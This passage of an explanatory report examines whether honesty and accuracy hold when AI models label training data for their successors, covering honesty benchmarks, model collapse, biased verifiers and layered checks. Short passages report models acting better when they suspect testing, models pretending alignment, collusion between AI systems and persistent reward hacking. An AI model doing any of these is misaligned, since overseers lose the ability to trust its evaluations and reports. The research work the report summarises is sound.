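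The honesty score is the share of responses that are not lies, including evasive responses and cases where the model has no stable belief. These make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model, so the score could mislead a developer who is testing a successor. Suppose the old model has a stable belief and gives a clear answer in 70% of cases, and lies in 20% of those. Its score is 86%. If bad labels reduce the share of such cases to 60% for the successor, and it still lies in 20% of them, the score rises to 88%. A developer should therefore track lies, honest answers and evasions separately.

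Published margins of error may also leave out sampling error. Scale Labs uses a private set of 500 examples, which makes leaks less likely, and lists Claude 3 Opus at 79.0 ± 1.3. Sampling error on 500 examples would be about ±3.6 points, so the listed margin probably reflects only variation between repeated runs.

When Ren and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, models lied in 20% to 60% of cases. Some later models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives these scores:

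| Model | MASK honesty score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% |

According to the summary, Mythos Preview recovered from the decline in the other two models. Honesty scores can therefore fall between generations, and a fixed test can reveal the drop, though these results do not show whether AI labels contributed to it. By the formula for separate samples, about 400 items per model are enough to detect a difference like 95.4% versus 90.3%. The system card also includes a test of whether models reject false premises, but Anthropic made it harder, so its results cannot be compared with those in earlier system cards. To track honesty across versions, a developer has to keep running an old test alongside the new one.

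Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion had influenced a model's choice in 43% of its behavioral audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that behaves better when tested could keep its honesty score while becoming less honest with users, so a stable score is weaker evidence that honesty has held than a falling score is that it has declined.

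## Do the protections last when each model helps train the next?

Developers usually use a gold set to compare a successor with the model just before it, so small losses can add up unnoticed. If five successors are each one point less accurate than the model before, a developer testing them on the same 1,000 questions would probably miss each drop. Comparing the fifth successor with the original model would almost certainly reveal the five-point loss, so developers should keep an old version for this purpose.

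Most of the experiments described so far trained only one successor. A safeguard that works for one round may stop working when its output shapes the next round's data.

### Generate, verify, retrain

Training on the answers that a verifier accepts becomes a loop when the newly trained model writes the next round's answers. The verifier can be a person, a program or an AI judge.

Without a verifier, models tend to get worse over the rounds, which researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes the process as a random walk. A model that learns an average from 100 samples gets it slightly wrong. The next model learns from samples around that wrong average and adds another error. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error grows from 0.1 after one round to 1.0 after 100 rounds. Generating many more samples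 each round slows this growth, but *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that extra samples cannot make later models better than the first without a filter or new real data.

A verifier can, because it brings in outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when that information is imperfect. In the paper's model, the verifier has an estimate of the right value and accepts any answer close enough to that estimate. The estimate can be off, but the true value lies within the range the verifier accepts.

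In a simplified case, the truth is 1.0, the verifier's estimate is 0.8, and the first model's answers average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts answers within 1.4 of its estimate, from −0.6 to 2.2. About 74% of the answers pass, but the verifier rejects many more high answers than low ones, so the accepted answers average 1.14. The next model learns that average, which is about half as far from 0.8 as the first model's was. The average moves closer with each model until it reaches 0.8, where the verifier rejects high and low answers equally.

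If each round exactly halves the distance to the verifier's belief, the model moves from 1.5 to 1.15, 0.98, 0.89 and 0.84. The middle column below gives the resulting errors, and the other two give the errors under a more lenient filter and a stricter one.

| Round | Error if each round closes 10% of the distance | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
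| 2 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In every column, the model comes close to the truth before it reaches the verifier's belief. A stricter filter speeds this up but doesn't change the endpoint. A developer could get a very accurate model by stopping at the right round, but would need to know the truth to identify that round.

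Whether the loop helps depends on the model's initial error. A final error of 0.20 is a clear improvement for a model that started at 0.50, but it is four times the initial error of a model that started at 0.05. The loop is therefore risky for a successor that is already more accurate than its judge.

### The theorem

Yi and colleagues proved the general result for linear regression, in which a model estimates p numbers from noisy data. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's belief is at most

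ρ^(2k) × (starting squared distance) + pσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k − j) − 1) / n_j, for j from 0 to k − 1

Here σ is the size of the noise, and n_j is the number of accepted samples per estimated value in round j. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the distance that can remain after one round, apart from sampling noise. It depends on how strict the filter is.

The first part shrinks toward zero over the rounds. The second part is sampling noise, which also disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. With ρ at 0.5, one number to estimate, noise of 1 and a constant 100 accepted samples per round, the noise part stays below 0.007. The model then typically ends up within about 0.08 of the verifier's belief, and the formula does not include the true value.

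The early gains come from reducing random variation. If many developers each trained a first model on a different small dataset, their models would scatter around the truth. Filtering pulls all of them toward the same point, which reduces the scatter but shifts their average away from the truth. With an initial scatter of 0.5 and a filter that halves each model's distance to that point every round, the typical error falls to 0.27 after one round and 0.19 after three, then rises slightly to 0.20. The rise is small in this example because the verifier is much more accurate than the typical first model.

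The theorem assumes that the verifier stays the same. When a model judges its own answers, as in DeepSeek's system, the verifier's belief changes along with the model. In the simple case above, the filter would then always remove answers equally from both sides and would not pull the model toward any fixed value. The model's average would wander much as it does without a verifier, while its answers became less varied.

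### What happened in the experiments

Yi and colleagues first checked the theorem on simulated regression data. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimates moved to the verifier's belief instead of the truth, and a stricter filter got them there faster. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulation was built to match the theorem's assumptions.

Their second test used a model that generates images of handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. The verifier was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, using up to 60,000 real images, so it had far more information than the generator. In each round, the researchers kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real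 images. Without filtering, quality got much worse. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or even declined.

The results were less favorable on a second measure, which tests how well the model accounts for real images it has not seen. The score improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real images (again, lower is better). Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round changed how fast the score improved early on but hardly affected the final score. Meanwhile, the images kept getting sharper, which was what the verifier selected for. Similarly, an AI judge's scores can rise while accuracy falls.

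The third test used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarize news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written reference summaries. The model's score on new articles rose at first and then leveled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting level.

This verifier had the reference summaries, so the experiment did not test a biased verifier on language. Word overlap is a poor measure of truth, because a summary can match nearly every word of the reference and still get a name wrong. SmolLM2 is more than a thousand times smaller than the largest open models, and the researchers used a simple accept-or-reject filter instead of reinforcement learning. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single "true model" for training to approach. None of their experiments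 measured truthfulness or honesty. The mechanism could well apply to larger models, since a biased filter still removes more answers on one side, but the experiments do not show how many rounds it would take.

Related work suggests checking the data only in the first round is not enough. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that models trained repeatedly on their own answers could gradually become less safe, even when those answers were safe at first. Their study measured refusals, not honesty. Ordinary tests may also detect problems late. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), standard validation scores initially stayed stable even as the range of the model's predictions narrowed.

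### Keeping human data in the mix

A common remedy for model collapse is to keep human data in every round. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), earlier studies found that models degrade without limit when each round's synthetic data replaces the old data. If developers instead add the synthetic data to the old data, the damage stays bounded.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measured the effect of adding new human text. When a small neural model learned only from synthetic text, its error on human text rose in every generation, and by the sixth its coverage of rare words had fallen to 4% of the starting value. With 30% new human text in each generation, both measures settled within two generations, but rare-word coverage was only 41% of its starting value. Using a model's confidence in its own text as a filter is also risky. In another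 experiment, which retrained a language model with 125 million parameters for ten generations, keeping only the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability led to collapse, whereas keeping a random half did not.

Human data can also counteract a biased verifier. In the worked example, let a share h of each round's data be correct human answers, which average 1.0, and let the rest be answers that passed the verifier. If a share ρ of the distance to the verifier's belief remains after each round of filtering, the final error is

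0.2 × (1 − h) × (1 − ρ) / (1 − (1 − h) × ρ)

| Share of human answers | Final error if filtering closes 10% of the distance | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Human data changes where the model ends up, while a stricter filter alone does not. But a small share of human data does little against a filter that pulls the model strongly, much as a few human labels do little when a developer just mixes them with many AI labels. When human answers are in the mix, strictness also affects the final error, because a stricter biased filter pulls the model further from those answers in each round. A lenient filter, though, needs more rounds and lets more random mistakes through.

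The example assumes that the human answers are correct and cover the question. A large archive of human text can keep a model's language varied even if the archive doesn't include the year a particular bridge opened. If the verifier has the wrong year, the developer needs human-verified answers about that bridge, or at least about the kind of question the verifier gets wrong.

A learned filter has the same requirement. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a network to select data that pull a model back toward an estimate based on samples labeled as good. In theory this prevents collapse without ever-larger datasets, but the estimate depends on the labels, which a machine supplied in their experiment.

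Keeping human data also depends on knowing which data are human. A developer can set aside a verified collection at the start, but new text from the web may come from a model. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) studied mathematically what happens when a model's past outputs return as training examples. They found that methods resembling data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering help under some conditions and fail under others.

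### Do several protections catch different errors?

A developer will probably combine protections, hoping that one catches what another misses. If three checks each miss 20% of bad labels, 0.8% of bad labels get past all three when the misses are independent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but 20% do when the checks all miss the same labels.

Real checks probably fall in between. In the last column below, 10% of the bad labels are so convincing that every check misses them. Each check also misses about 11% of the remaining bad labels, independently of the other checks, so each check alone still misses 20% of all bad labels.

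| Number of checks | Missed by all, independent | Missed by all, same errors | Missed by all, 10% always convincing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 20% | 10.0% |

When some errors are convincing, a second check is useful but a fourth adds almost nothing, because about 99% of the bad labels left after three checks are convincing ones. Repeating the same checks in every generation has a similar effect. An ordinary error that gets through once may be caught the next time, but a convincing one can pass every time, so each successor keeps learning it.

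Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far alignment methods share their weaknesses. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might cause a method to fail. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels had five of these conditions in common:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
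- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training on bad examples causes broader misbehavior.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- What a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The two methods that use AI labels shared a sixth condition, collusion between AI systems. Debate and representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal representations, complemented each other much better, since only the last condition in the list affected both.

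Dung and Mai based these judgments on argument rather than experiments, and they describe them as exploratory. Their analysis doesn't cover most of the protections discussed here, but the same question applies to them. For example, hundreds of web pages might repeat a false date. Every judge on a panel may have memorized it, and a document check will find support for it. A human auditor who uses a search engine may confirm it, and whoever wrote the gold answer may have used the same pages. Source records won't help either, because nobody has a reason to suspect the labeler. No program can test the date, and the other five protections can all miss the error for essentially the same reason. Looking up the date in the original archive would add more protection than another check that relies on the same pages.

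Some experimental evidence of shared failures comes from another area, safeguards against misuse. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), an earlier test of seven such safeguards found that failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs it could measure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the overlap between safeguards to how difficult each case was. If bad labels behave similarly, even checks that work in different ways will tend to miss the same difficult ones.

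### Several safeguards over several rounds

The closest test of combined safeguards over several rounds is by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a chat model with 410 million parameters in four rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote new pairs of answers, and a reward model with seven billion parameters labeled them in place of people. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. They then varied three choices:

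- Whether to train the small reward model on all the labels so far, only the newest ones or a sample of each round's.
- Whether to use only the newest reward model or combine it with those from earlier rounds.
- Whether to start each round from the original chat model, the latest one or a blend of the two.

Keeping all the labels and restarting from the original chat model worked best. The small reward model's scores matched the large one's more closely with each round, though the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some reward hacking remained. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it could not recover from the reward hacking of the first two rounds. Restarting avoids this because the new model doesn't start from the previous one's parameters, but errors can still reach it through the labels.

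Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not clearly beat using the newest one when the models had 70 million parameters. At 160 million parameters, the averaged models improved considerably, and by the fourth round their results came close to those from keeping all the labels.

In this experiment, the large reward model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the successors moved toward that model's preferences, which the experiment treated as the truth. If the large model had given high scores to confident falsehoods, more rounds of fresh labels could have made the successors less truthful while their scores rose. The gains show that fresh labels and restarts reduce the exploitation of a small reward model, but not that they correct flaws in the large model that supplies the labels.

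No published study appears to have trained several generations of language models with a combination of audits, panels, program or document checks, source records and gold sets, and then measured the models' honesty. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that if a model changes the process that selects its successors, developers have to check the old guarantees again. It calls it an open question how well safety requirements hold up over longer sequences of updates.

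Evidence from real models shows only that truthfulness can fall from one release to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive versions of open chat models and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points per generation, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 4.5. Developers change many things between releases, so this doesn't show that AI labels caused the decline. Some of the decline could also come from changes in how the models respond to the test's stylistic cues.
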